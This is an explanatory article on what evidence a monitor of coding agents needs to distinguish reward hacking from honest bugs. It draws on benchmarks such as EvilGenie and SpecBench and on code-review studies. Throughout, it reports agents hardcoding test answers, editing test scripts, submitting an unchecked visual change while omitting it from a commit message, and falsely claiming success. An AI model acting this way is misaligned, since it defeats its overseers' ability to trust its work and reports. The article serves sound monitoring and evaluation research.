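# What a code monitor needs to see to tell gaming from honest error

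## Gaming, honest error and the evidence a monitor can read

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by reading and editing files, running commands and using the output to choose its next step. Agents now produce more code than people can read, so developers often put a monitor between the agent and whatever depends on its work. A monitor is a model, program or person that reads evidence about the work and returns a verdict or a suspicion score. When the work is wrong, the monitor may also have to judge whether the agent cheated on the check or made a mistake. Researchers call the cheating reward hacking, specification gaming or just gaming. How well a monitor can tell gaming from a mistake depends on its information set, which is the exact evidence it receives.

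### One failed test, three explanations

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the number of primes from 1 to n, inclusive. The agent can see three tests, which expect 4 for n = 10, 8 for n = 20 and 25 for n = 100. The reviewer holds back a fourth test, which expects 31 for n = 127, and runs it afterwards. Here are three possible submissions.

```python
# table version
def count_primes(n):
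    return {10: 4, 20: 8, 100: 25}.get(n, 0)

# off-by-one version (is_prime is a correct helper)
def count_primes(n):
    return sum(is_prime(k) for k in range(2, n))

# four-divisor version
def count_primes(n):
    return sum(k in (2, 3, 5, 7) or all(k % d for d in (2, 3, 5, 7))
               for k in range(2, n + 1))
```

All three pass the visible tests and fail the held-out one. The table version stores the three expected answers and returns 0 for anything else. The off-by-one version contains a real algorithm, but Python's `range` stops just short of its upper limit, so the function never examines n itself. This doesn't affect the results for 10, 20 or 100, since none of them is prime, but for 127 the function returns 30. The four-divisor version counts a number as prime unless 2, 3, 5 or 7 divides it. That rule works up to 120 but fails at 121, which is 11 × 11, so the function returns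 32 for 127.

A failed held-out test alone can't distinguish the table version from the off-by-one version. The final code makes the gaming in the table version obvious, since it is hard to write a table by accident while trying to count primes. The code also suggests that the off-by-one version is an honest error, because it uses a general method and has a common bug. More held-out inputs would help a little, because the table version fails on almost all of them, while the off-by-one version fails only when n is prime.

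The four-divisor version is the hard one to classify. The agent may have thought four divisors were enough, or it may have noticed that the visible tests stop at 100 and picked the simplest rule that would pass them. The code and every test result are the same either way, so a monitor needs evidence of how the agent wrote the code, including whether it tried a larger n and saw a wrong answer, wrote a full primality check and then cut it back, or warned the user about large inputs.

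Real cases fall along the same range. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to make a lookup in Django, a web framework, reject non-boolean values. It added the guard `self.rhs not in (True, False)` in the right place, along with a test. The integer 1 still gets through because Python treats it as equal to True, but nothing about the patch suggests gaming.

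The forum post *Why do models task game* has a murkier example. An agent running DeepSeek v4 Pro had to bring a chart engine's rendering time under 150 milliseconds. It twice reverted edits that changed the picture, noted several times that the automated pipeline would not check the picture, and finally submitted such an edit anyway, reasoning that the change "might be considered a feature, not a bug". Its commit message left the visual change out. A monitor with only the commit message would learn of a faster chart engine. The two reversals are what make the innocent reading hard to sustain, because they show the agent treating the picture as part of the job. (This was rare behaviour, in 2 of 77 runs.)

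### What the agent knew

An agent games a check when it passes by a method it had reason to know does not do the task. It makes an honest error when it tries to do the task as asked but produces wrong or incomplete work. The two differ in what the agent knew or intended, which no monitor observes directly.

Much of the literature defines reward hacking more loosely. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes it as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for behaviour that satisfies an evaluation signal without fulfilling the intended task. Neither definition depends on what the agent knew, so the off-by-one version could arguably qualify.

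*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the pass rate on held-out tests from the pass rate on visible tests and counts any positive gap as reward hacking. All three versions of the prime counter get the maximum gap of 1. On the benchmark's 30 large programming tasks, weaker models had larger gaps, which inability alone would also produce. But one agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a hash table of memorised test inputs, which was clearly not a mistake. The gap is a fair measure of how far visible tests overstate quality, but a poor guide to whether the cause is gaming or honest error.

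*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a counterfactual test for identifying an agent's aim from the outside. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. If an empty function were certain to pass the visible tests, an agent that only wanted them to pass would find it as good as the table, but an agent that wanted to count primes would not. The definition also depends on the agent's beliefs. In one of the paper's examples, a man on his way to murder his uncle accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be the uncle. He did not intend that death, because he did not know who the pedestrian was.

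Ward and colleagues also give a version that relies on behaviour alone, but it matches the belief-based one only if the agent is robustly optimal, and coding agents are not. The advice to vary the situation and watch what the agent does is still useful in practice. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a procedure that generates scenarios close to the observed run and keeps adding more until the evidence is conclusive or the budget runs out. For the four-divisor version, an investigator could rerun the task with the visible tests removed. If the agent then wrote a full primality check nearly every time, the small test inputs probably caused the shortcut.

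Asking the agent takes less work, but the results are mixed. The evaluation group METR asked OpenAI's o3 ten times whether a cheating plan it had just produced fitted the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). On some other tasks, o3 reliably defended what it had done. In one task, the instructions allowed only a few operations, and models kept using forbidden ones. METR left that task out of its tally because reviewers could not tell whether the models were following a learned strategy or had forgotten the rule.

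Knowing for certain what an agent did does not establish what it was trying to do. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted answer files and bugs in text games so that a program could record exactly when an agent exploited one. They acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity, or that a weak model may trigger a bug by accident. Their evidence for intent is reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working something out) and repetition, since a model that hacked once almost always hacked again in later games.

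Institutions that judge people also have to tell misconduct from honest error. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025), which covers US-funded health research, excludes honest error from misconduct. It tells committees to weigh whether the error was a single event or part of a pattern, whether most of the errors pushed the data towards the hypothesis, whether other researchers could easily have made the same mistake, and whether the person took reasonable steps to get it right. These factors apply rather well to code if "the visible tests" replaces "the hypothesis".

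The underlying rule's category of recklessness also fits the four-divisor version. According to Foley & Lardner's *Research Misconduct*, misconduct may be intentional, knowing or reckless, and reckless means indifferent to a known risk. An agent that saw the count go wrong above 120 and submitted without reporting it had reason to know of the problem, so that is gaming. If the agent never considered 121, it made an honest error, even if the relevant mathematics was somewhere in its training data. Many runs will fall between these two cases.

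### The kinds of evidence and their authors

The agent under suspicion has written or handled most of what a monitor might read, so this table shows who writes each piece of evidence. The harness is the software that runs the agent, executes its commands and records the results.

| Evidence | Who writes it | What it adds in the prime-counting case |
|---|---|---|
| Task text | User, or a third party on a benchmark | Makes leaving out n a defect |
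| Final code | Agent | Exposes the table; leaves the four-divisor motive open |
| Diff (lines added and removed) | A tool computes it from the agent's edits | Would also expose a change to the test file |
| Visible tests | User or third party, unless the agent edits them | All pass; no input exceeds 100 |
| Held-out tests | Third party or reviewing side | All three versions fail, on different inputs |
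| Command log | Harness records what the agent chose to run | Whether the agent tried n above 120 |
| Tool outputs | Harness and the programs it runs, sometimes with outsiders' text | Whether a wrong count appeared before submission |
| Reasoning trace | Agent | May give the reason for stopping at 7, or omit it |
| Final summary | Agent | "All tests pass" is true of all three |
| Repository | User and third parties, before the run | Whether a correct primality helper already existed |
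| Other attempts | The same or other agents; harness records them | Whether the shortcut is habitual |

The evidence a monitor reads usually has more than one author. A command log accurately records what ran, but the agent chose the commands. Tool outputs can include a web page written by a stranger, which may contain a prompt injection, text that a model treats as an instruction when it reads it. A test's independence depends on who last edited it.

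Guo and colleagues sort evidence by whether anyone has checked it. They use "testimony" for the agent's own text, including test output from its run. They use "structured evidence" for material that the reviewing side has selected and organised but not verified. Evidence is "grounded" only when it comes from a check that the reviewing side ran itself, such as a test or a program analysis. A list of "requirements covered" can therefore look like an audit while relying on the agent's unverified claims.

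An agent's account of its own work is sometimes false. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2 percent of 8,600 real coding sessions, including false claims that a review agent had approved the work. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that neither agent nor reviewer inspects the whole of a large codebase, so the evidence a reviewer needs is missing unless the surrounding system records it. If the harness throws away tool outputs, no later monitor can determine whether the agent saw the wrong count.

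### When a piece of evidence counts

Evidence helps to separate gaming from honest error only if it turns up more often under one than under the other. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, given gaming) ÷ P(evidence, given honest error)

Odds express a probability as a comparison, so one gamed run for every nine honest errors gives odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule then says how far the evidence should move a monitor:

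posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the odds of gaming are again 1 to 9 among submissions that pass the visible tests and fail a held-out one, and that a literal table of expected answers appears in 60 percent of the gamed submissions and 1 percent of the honest errors. Finding a table then has a likelihood ratio of 60, which changes the odds to 60 to 9 and raises the probability of gaming from 10 percent to about 87 percent. A summary reading "all tests pass" appears about equally often in both groups, so its ratio is close to 1 and it should barely change the estimate. Finding no table is evidence against gaming, though weaker in this example, with a ratio of 0.40 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.4.

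Real ratios of this kind are scarce, because few studies count honest failures separately. One can be calculated from *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), which gave agents programming-contest problems with some tests held out. Leaving aside heuristic solutions, which the benchmark classes separately, Claude Code gamed 3 of 145 well-posed problems and honestly failed 51. One of the 3 gamed solutions passed all the visible tests and then failed a held-out one, as did 2 of the 51 honest failures. The ratio is therefore 8.5, but it is very uncertain, since a different result in one gamed run would change it to 0 or 17. Most of the signal also comes from passing the visible tests, which 49 of the 51 honest failures did not do.

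When someone reports that a kind of evidence "detects gaming", the comparison group is worth checking. Many experiments compare gamed work with honest, correct work. A failed held-out test separates those two groups very well, because correct code almost never fails one. But it may not help at all in telling gaming from honest error among submissions that all passed the visible tests.

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the pieces of evidence are independent within each group, gaming and honest error. A code comment, a commit message and a final summary that all call the four-divisor rule "efficient" are closer to one piece of evidence than three, because the same agent wrote them in the same run. Agent-written evidence can also become less informative over time. If agents stop writing down their reasons for a shortcut, clean reasoning traces become more common in gaming cases,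 which makes them weaker evidence against gaming.

### Scoring the monitor

Suppose a monitor examines 100 failed submissions, of which 20 are gamed and 80 are honest errors. It flags 16 of the gamed submissions and 8 of the honest errors.

- The true positive rate is the share of bad cases flagged: 16 of 20, or 80 percent.
- The false positive rate is the share of good cases wrongly flagged: 8 of 80, or 10 percent. "Good" here means not gamed, although the code is still broken.
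- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 16 of 24, or 67 percent.

A flag is evidence of gaming, with a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 10 = 8. Multiplying the prior odds of 20 to 80 by 8 gives odds of 2 to 1, which is the same 67 percent. Precision would fall if gaming were rarer, even if both rates stayed the same.

Those figures depend on the score at which the monitor flags a case, but AUC (also written AUROC) does not. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen gamed case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen case that was not gamed, with ties counting half. For example, if two gamed runs score 90 and 40, and three honest errors score 60, 20 and 10, the gamed run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

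A monitor with a respectable AUC can still be unusable at a given threshold. Quan and colleagues found that GPT-5 Nano had an AUC of 0.817 in separating hacks from clean responses, but at the common cut-off of 0.5 it wrongly flagged 35 percent of the clean responses. In METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), the best monitors reached an AUC of 0.96 for reward hacking, and at a fixed false positive rate of 5 percent the best monitors caught 80 to 90 percent of true positives. The METR figures come from comparisons with benign runs, which are not the same as honest failures.

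Studies of patch review use a different pair of numbers, because their question is whether the patch works. Catch is the share of defective patches that the reviewer rejects, and over-rejection is the share of acceptable patches that it rejects. Guo and colleagues also let the reviewer answer "uncertain". For example, a reviewer might reject 7 of 10 defective patches, accept 2 and be uncertain about 1. Of 10 acceptable patches, it might accept 6, reject 3 and be uncertain about 1. Catch is then 0.7 and over-rejection 0.3, since uncertain verdicts stay in the denominators. The miss rate, the share of defective patches accepted, is 0.2. Coverage, the share of all cases decided, is 18 of 20, or 0.9. Risk, the error rate among those decisions, is 5 of 18, or 0.28. Rejecting the table version adds the same amount to catch as rejecting the off-by-one version, so a high catch rate is no evidence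 that a reviewer can recognise gaming.

### When the difference matters

Telling gaming from honest error matters a great deal in training, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Rogero (2026) argues in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that a model that cheats successfully in training becomes more inclined to cheat. An honest bug that slips past the tests also earns undeserved reward, but the obvious fix is a better test. Gaming needs a more careful fix. METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses, and suggests using the monitor to find exploits and then patching the scoring code. If the monitor mistook ordinary bugs for cheating, developers would try to patch exploits that don't exist.

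Benchmark audits need the distinction for another reason, which is that gamed work can be good code. Rogero cites an audit by Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The auditing model judged that in 63 percent of the successful solutions, Claude had retrieved a known fix instead of deriving one. Those fixes may work, but they are weak evidence of whether the model could have solved the problem itself, which the benchmark score is supposed to measure.

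Investigating an incident means, almost by definition, working out what the agent was trying to do. When OpenAI's models attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to cheat on tests they had been set, investigators had to determine the agents' goal as well as which commands they ran. The goal matters because a misdirected script and a deliberate search for answers need different fixes.

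A merge gate, the check that code must pass before it joins the main codebase, needs evidence about whether the code works and can mostly ignore motive, because its job is to keep broken code out. If the correct output is 31, an honest mistake that returns 30 fails the user just as a lookup table that returns 0 does. Evidence about motive becomes useful afterwards, when somebody has to decide whether to fix the function, fix the tests or stop trusting the agent.

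## What human code reviewers look for

Before coding agents, the monitor was usually a human code reviewer, a colleague who read a change, commented on it and decided whether it could be merged into the main codebase. Researchers have catalogued the questions reviewers ask, watched them work and, in a few experiments, changed what they saw. Nearly all of this research assumes that the developer who wrote the change was acting in good faith, so it is a better guide to how people find mistakes than to how they recognise gaming.

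### The questions reviewers ask

Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues (2018), in *Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review*, collected 900 discussion threads from three large open-source projects, OpenStack, Android and Qt. Each thread began with a reviewer's question. The researchers sorted the threads by hand and arrived at seven needs:

- **Alternative solutions:** would a different approach work, or work better?
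- **Correct understanding:** has the reviewer read the change correctly?
- **Rationale:** why does the project need this change, and why did the author build it this way?
- **Code context:** how does the surrounding code use this part, and in what situations does it run?
- **Necessity:** could the author simplify this part or leave it out?
- **Specialised expertise:** who knows enough to fix a problem the reviewer has spotted?
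- **Splitting:** should this be several separate changes?

Questions about alternatives were by far the most common, followed by those about understanding and then rationale. Questions about splitting were the rarest, although the developers interviewed considered small changes very important.

None of the seven needs concerns the author's honesty. The published example closest to gaming is a comment objecting to hard-coded digits and to an example that was there "just to make the tests pass". Pascarella and colleagues filed it under specialised expertise, because the commenter wanted a better way to do the job. They counted only written questions, so they would also have missed any suspicion that a reviewer kept private.

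Reviewers usually got their answers from the author. For almost every kind of question, the median wait for a first reply was under seven hours, though about 18 percent of threads never received one. An OpenStack reviewer said of confusing changes that "you just ask him, and they are forced to answer you". One developer in a focus group at a software company described walking over to the colleague who had written the code.

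### Rationale and risk

*How Do Software Engineers Understand Code Changes?* (Tao, Dang and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey that asked 180 Microsoft engineers how important 15 kinds of information were and how hard each was to get. The engineers rated the reason for a change as both the most important and the easiest to find. The researchers were surprised that it was so easy to find, so they interviewed 23 of the engineers by email. Seventeen said the reason is easy to find if the change's author has written an informative description. One engineer remembered a change labelled "refactor code" that did much more than refactor, which left him guessing at its purpose.

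The engineers had more trouble working out whether a change would break code elsewhere. This was the only item to score above 2 for both importance and difficulty, on scales from 0 to 3. They ran tests or traced the affected code by hand, and found neither method very satisfying.

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, also studied Microsoft teams, using observation, interviews, surveys and hundreds of review comments. Developers said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but the reviews were less about defects than they expected. The central part of reviewing was understanding the change.

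More recent observations suggest why the reason for a change matters so much. In *Code Review Comprehension*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) watched ten experienced reviewers work through 25 changes from their own queues. The reviewers typically gathered context first, then compared the code with the solution they had expected and the one they considered ideal. In *Code Review as Decision-Making*, Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2025) saw a similar order in 34 reviews at a multinational company, where developers established context and rationale before they analysed the code.

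An expectation of this kind makes a shortcut stand out. A reviewer who expects a general primality test will wonder why the four-divisor prime counter stops at 7. That expectation comes from the task and the reviewer's own experience, so the diff alone doesn't supply it.

### Experiments on what reviewers see

Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Driven Code Review*, tested the advice that reviewers should read a change's tests before its production code, the code that does the work. They had 92 developers review one or two changes to a small Java game. Each change contained bugs, such as a wrong boundary check, and maintainability issues, such as a misleading name, nearly all of which the researchers had planted. They randomly assigned reviewers to see the tests first, the production code first, or only the production code.

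| What the reviewer saw | Production bugs found | Production maintainability issues found | Test bugs found | Test maintainability issues found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests first | 28% | 8% | 40% | 18% | 7 min 11 s |
| Production code first | 33% | 21% | 17% | 13% | 6 min 27 s |
| Production code only | 28% | 18% | n/a | n/a | 5 min 29 s |

Reading the tests first more than tripled the odds of finding a bug in them, after the researchers allowed for experience, review time and other factors. It also cut the odds of finding a maintainability issue in the production code by 71 percent. No other difference was statistically significant, including those in production bugs and review time. Two outside developers who didn't know which version each reviewer had seen found no difference in the quality of the review comments.

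Reviewers who never saw the tests found about as many production bugs as reviewers who did. With no more than about 60 reviews per condition, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it doesn't support the idea that showing people the tests automatically helps them find faults in the code. The order in which reviewers saw the tests and production code did change where they looked. That could matter for gaming, because an agent can cheat by weakening a test, and a reviewer who starts with the production code may give the test file less attention. Of the 103 developers the researchers surveyed, only 18 percent said they always or almost always started with the tests, and many just followed the order of their review tool.

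The other experiment, in *Primers or Reminders?*, was about comments from earlier reviewers. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) suspected that seeing such a comment might focus a reviewer on one kind of bug at the expense of others. Each of 85 developers reviewed one of two code changes. Both changes had three planted bugs, two of one kind and one of another. About half the developers saw a comment pointing out one of the two similar bugs, and the researchers counted how many developers found each of the other two.

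In the first change, the comment pointed out a missing check for an empty ("null") input, which reviewers don't normally look for. Of the 21 developers who saw the comment, 13 found the second bug of that kind, compared with 2 of the 17 who didn't see it. The odds ratio was about 12, but its confidence interval runs from 2 to 68 because the groups were small. In the second change, the comment pointed out a mishandled corner case, a more familiar kind of bug. Of the 22 developers who saw that comment, 10 found the matching bug, compared with 8 of the 25 who didn't see it, which is not a significant difference.

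The comments did not significantly reduce detection of the other kind of bug either. In the first change, developers found it in 14 of 21 reviews with the comment and 14 of 17 without it. In the second, they found it in 13 of 22 reviews with the comment and 16 of 25 without it. Spadini and colleagues concluded that comments act as helpful reminders and do not distract. However, the evidence that comments help comes from only one kind of bug, and the groups were too small to rule out a moderate distraction effect.

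Some of the reviewers' explanations for what they missed are more worrying when code may be gaming the tests. Several said they had assumed the tests covered all the corner cases, or that the tests had steered them away from the case in question. Code written to fit the visible tests is more likely to pass review when reviewers make that assumption.

There is less evidence on other ways of arranging a change. Di Biase and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, found in a controlled experiment that reviewers raised fewer false positives when a change was split into separate parts. Findings on the order of files conflict. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues cite work by Fregnan and colleagues in which reviewers were worse at finding defects in files the tool showed last. However, Spadini and colleagues cite an experiment by Baum and colleagues that found no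 substantial evidence that reordering the parts of a change has an effect.

All these experiments used ordinary defects and measured how well people find mistakes. No participant had to decide whether the code's author had cheated.

### When the author is an agent

Agents usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change with a written description that others can review before merging. A reviewer can ask the agent why the code looks the way it does, but unlike a colleague who remembers writing it, a new session may have only the code and the description to go on. METR's experience with o3 also suggests that a model's account of its own conduct is not always reliable. The agent writes the description too, so a reviewer who relies on it is taking the agent's word for what it did.

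*Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) brings together several studies of this situation. In one, Gong and colleagues checked 23,247 pull requests by agents for mismatches between the description and the code. The most common mismatch was a "phantom change", where the description included work that was missing from the diff. Pull requests with serious mismatches were far less likely to be merged.

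This finding ranks the kinds of mismatch, so it does not mean that most agent descriptions are false. Human descriptions are not especially reliable either. Tao and colleagues cite Buse and Weimer's analysis of five open-source projects, in which only 67 percent of changes on average had a message that accurately described them. A phantom change on its own is therefore fairly weak evidence of gaming, because the agent may have made the edit, undone it and forgotten to update its description. A monitor can catch the mismatch by comparing the description with the diff, but it needs a transcript of the agent's run to see whether something like this happened.

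People also read code differently when they know a model wrote it. In an eye-tracking study by Khojah and colleagues, summarised by Estes and colleagues, reviewers spent longer on code labelled as AI-written and paid attention to whether its logic was correct. They also used the prompt that produced the code, as a statement of requirements or as documentation. This fits the earlier findings on rationale, since the prompt gives some of the context a reviewer would otherwise get from the author.

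Outside experiments, reviewers often give agents' work much less attention. Estes and colleagues report that most pull requests by agents receive no review, and that other agents often review the rest. They also cite interviews in which developers found agents' output hard to review and fell back on rules of thumb such as trusting passing tests. That rule offers no protection against gaming. Automatic testing may even draw reviewers' attention away from the tests. FORRT's replication catalogue entry *When testing meets code review* includes a 2026 study by Sun and colleagues in which reviewers discussed test improvements and defects less after projects adopted GitHub Actions, a service that can run tests automatically.

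People who review an agent's work sometimes refer to code outside the diff. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) analysed 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5 percent named existing code outside the change, such as a function the agent could have reused. The true share is probably higher, because the automatic method missed many references. The study found no robust difference in this share between agents' and humans' pull requests in the same repositories. It doesn't establish whether AI reviewers also benefit from this wider context.

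### What a transcript could answer

Estes and colleagues propose using the transcript to replace some of what reviewers used to learn from the author. They start with the seven needs from Pascarella and colleagues and add four that recur in studies of AI-written code: evidence that someone tested the change, its impact and completeness, whether the description matches the code, and which AI system produced it. They then rate how well a transcript meets each need. It meets a need "directly" if it records the information, though the reviewer still has to judge it, and "partly" if it contains signals the reviewer must interpret.

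| Reviewer's need | Does a transcript answer it? | What the proposed rules would extract |
|---|---|---|
| AI provenance | Directly | The agent, the model and the task prompt |
| Verification | Partly | Checks run after the last edit, who wrote each one, its result, and whether the agent changed a check between runs |
| Match between description and code | Partly | Claims in the agent's final message, compared with recorded events |
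| Understanding and rationale | Partly | The agent's stated reasoning before each edit it kept |
| Code context | Partly | Files the agent read but did not change, and search results it never opened |
| Necessity | Partly | Whether a failure appeared before the first edit |
| Alternative solutions | Partly | Edits the agent discarded or reversed, and the checks that followed |
| Impact and completeness | Partly | Whether the agent looked up and tested other uses of the code it edited, requirements it never acted on, and runs that hit a time or step limit |
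| Splitting | Partly | Edits grouped by the sub-goal they served, and added files that served none |
| Specialised expertise | Not at all | Nothing |

A program would number the steps in the transcript and classify each one as a search, an edit, a test run and so on. It would then apply the rules to produce a summary short enough to read beside the diff. Every item in the summary would cite the steps it came from, and a checker would confirm that those steps exist and contain the quoted text. The summary would label the agent's reasoning as the agent's explanation, to separate it from recorded results.

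Those safeguards keep the summary faithful to the transcript, but the agent's claims may still be false. Fixed rules can compare "tests pass" with a recorded test run. A vaguer claim, such as "handles all inputs", has no single event to match. Estes and colleagues suggest that a small model could help extract claims the rules can't handle. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the result would be structured evidence, not grounded evidence.

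Estes and colleagues illustrate the proposal with one agent's run on an open-source project but have not yet tested it on reviewers. They plan to give reviewers either the diff alone, the raw transcript or the extracted summary, and mainly measure how often reviewers approve incorrect changes. This experiment would not show whether the summaries help anyone tell gaming from honest error.

### Which needs bear on gaming

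The rules about checks are probably the most useful for detecting gaming. Suppose the agent's prime counter returned 7 for n = 20, and the agent changed the expected value in the test from 8 to 7 before running it again. A monitor that saw only the final "pass" would miss this change, but it would appear near the top of a list of checks changed between runs. It also matters who wrote each check, because an agent that misunderstands the task can build the same misunderstanding into its tests. Neither a changed check nor one written by the agent proves gaming, since an agent sometimes has good reason to correct a faulty test or to update one when the user has asked for different behaviour.

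Discarded edits are better evidence of what the agent knew. An agent that wrote a full primality check and then reduced it to testing four divisors had a correct solution and gave it up, though it may have had an innocent reason, such as speed. The two reversed edits in the chart-engine case are the same kind of evidence.

A test failure before the first edit is weak evidence of good faith. It suggests that the agent investigated the problem before trying to fix it, but an agent planning to hard-code the answers may also run the visible tests first, because their failure messages often contain the expected values. The rule of checking for a failure first is better suited to its original purpose, establishing whether the change was needed.

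A false description is stronger evidence of gaming when the transcript contradicts it. If the last test run failed and the final message reported success, the agent had received the result it misreported. It may have misread the output, so a monitor should check whether the failure was easy to miss. If the run hit its time limit, that is evidence against gaming, because running out of time is an ordinary explanation for unfinished work.

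Code context helps a monitor detect gaming when the list of files includes one the agent had no good reason to open, such as an answer key. The agent's stated rationale helps when the agent admits to a shortcut. Provenance helps mainly by supplying the task prompt, which a monitor needs to know what the agent was supposed to do.

The remaining needs are mostly about quality. A change that should have been split into three is harder to review, and one that breaks a distant part of the program may be dangerous, but honest authors often make both kinds. A need for specialist help is also weak evidence of motive.

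The eleven needs leave out two useful kinds of evidence: results from secret tests, and comparisons between independent attempts at the same task. Reviewers don't normally keep tests secret from their colleagues and rarely have several attempts to compare, but both are practical with agents.

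## Final code and held-out tests: the EvilGenie benchmark

Held-out tests are among the easiest evidence to collect about an agent. EvilGenie compares them with three other ways of detecting gaming: checks for edits to the test files, an AI judge that reads the final code, and human review. Gabor and colleagues released the benchmark in November 2025 and revised it in May 2026.

### Contest problems with room to cheat

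Gabor and colleagues took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. For each problem, the agent got a folder containing the problem statement, a solution template, a file of test cases and a script that ran them. The agent could edit everything in the folder, so it could copy expected answers into its code, write code that read them from the test file, or rewrite the script. The researchers had removed a random 30 percent of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent.

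EvilGenie tested OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5), Anthropic's Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each agent had ten minutes per problem and no web search.

The paper defines reward hacking as optimising a reward signal at the expense of the designer's intent. In practice, the researchers counted hardcoding answers to test cases and tampering with the tests or the script. They classed "heuristic solutions", which have some real structure but don't solve the general problem, separately as misaligned but not reward hacking. In one example, Claude Code used brute force on small inputs and returned 0 for all large ones. Gabor and colleagues note that this could be a best effort by an agent that couldn't find the full solution. The four-divisor prime counter would probably count as a heuristic solution too.

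Whether heuristic solutions count as gaming affects the results more than the choice of detector does. Claude Code hardcoded answers on 2.1 percent of the well-posed problems and submitted heuristic solutions on 20.7 percent, so its gaming rate is about 2 percent if heuristics are excluded and about 23 percent if they are included. Reporting heuristics as a separate category is sensible, but it doesn't show which ones were honest attempts.

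EvilGenie also sets aside nine problems with faulty tests, labeled ambiguous. In one, the task is to find any pair of numbers with a certain property. When the input is 1, a huge number of pairs qualify, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1), so an agent is very unlikely to pass without hardcoding that pair. Codex hardcoded answers on four of these nine problems, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. On the other 145 problems, Codex hardcoded answers on one, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on none.

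### What the held-out tests caught

Converting the paper's percentages into counts gives this breakdown of the three agents' 435 submissions to the well-posed problems:

| Label after review | Passed every test | Passed visible tests, failed a held-out test | Failed a visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 258 | 4 | 132 |
| Heuristic solution | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| Gamed | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Deleted the test files after passing | 5 | 0 | 0 |

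Nine submissions passed the visible tests and then failed a held-out one. Two of them were gamed with hardcoded solutions, three used heuristics, and four were honest attempts, of which three used algorithms that were too slow and one missed an edge case. Anyone who treated this pattern of test results as proof of gaming would have been wrong about seven of the nine submissions, or about four if the heuristics also counted as gaming.

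As with the prime counter, the number of failed held-out tests helps a little to tell gaming from honest error, since each of the four honest attempts failed only one. But agents often combine a real algorithm with a few hardcoded answers, and those mixtures can pass many held-out tests.

The held-out tests also missed three of the five gamed submissions. Two came from Claude Code, which hardcoded some answers and still failed the visible tests, so a monitor that examined only passing work would have skipped them. The third came from Gemini CLI and passed every test. On the nine faulty problems, three of the nine gamed submissions also passed the held-out tests.

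Larger programs have the same problem. In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues describe a SQL database that passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the held-out ones. The agent had written a separate handler for each SQL feature, and the handlers failed when a query combined them. The researchers do not consider this deliberate. They classified the generated systems by hand and found that deliberate exploits were rare and failures to combine features were much more common.

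The run that produced their hash-table compiler had earlier produced a genuine 7,900-line compiler, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. The search program running the agent kept whichever draft scored best on the visible tests, so it chose the hash table. The agent wrote the table, but it became the final submission partly because of that selection rule.

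*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025), a study of real repositories, suggests how often honest patches pass visible tests but fail hidden ones. The study checked one AI system's patches with tests that a different system had written from the same bug reports. The patching system had not seen those tests, so it could not have gamed them. Among the patches that passed them, 21.8 percent of those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 33.0 percent of those by GPT-4o failed the benchmark's own hidden tests. Weak generated tests explain some of these failures, but many visible tests in practice are also weak.

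In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) therefore do not count every such failure as reward hacking. They gave GPT-5 nano the visible tests, the hidden tests and the solution, and told it to flag only solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned hardcoded answers. Its verdicts agreed fairly well with human labels, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) between 0.60 and 0.81.

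### Edits to the test files

EvilGenie's check for changed test files went off six times, always for Gemini CLI. In five of those cases, the agent had deleted the files after passing the tests, apparently because it had learned to clean up after itself. The researchers called this misaligned but not gaming, since the agent gained nothing from it.

In the sixth case, Gemini CLI edited the test script after a failed run. According to its reasoning, it thought the script had an input/output problem, but the edit also removed the time limit. The researchers labelled this reward hacking, although the submitted solution was correct and passed the original script. That label is hard to defend if gaming means passing by a method that doesn't do the task.

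*FrogNano* (2026), which describes a small coding agent, uses an audit rubric that records separately whether a hacking behaviour was present and whether it could have affected the score. If an agent weakens a test that the grading software later restores, the behaviour is present but ineffective. It may still be evidence of what the agent was trying to do.

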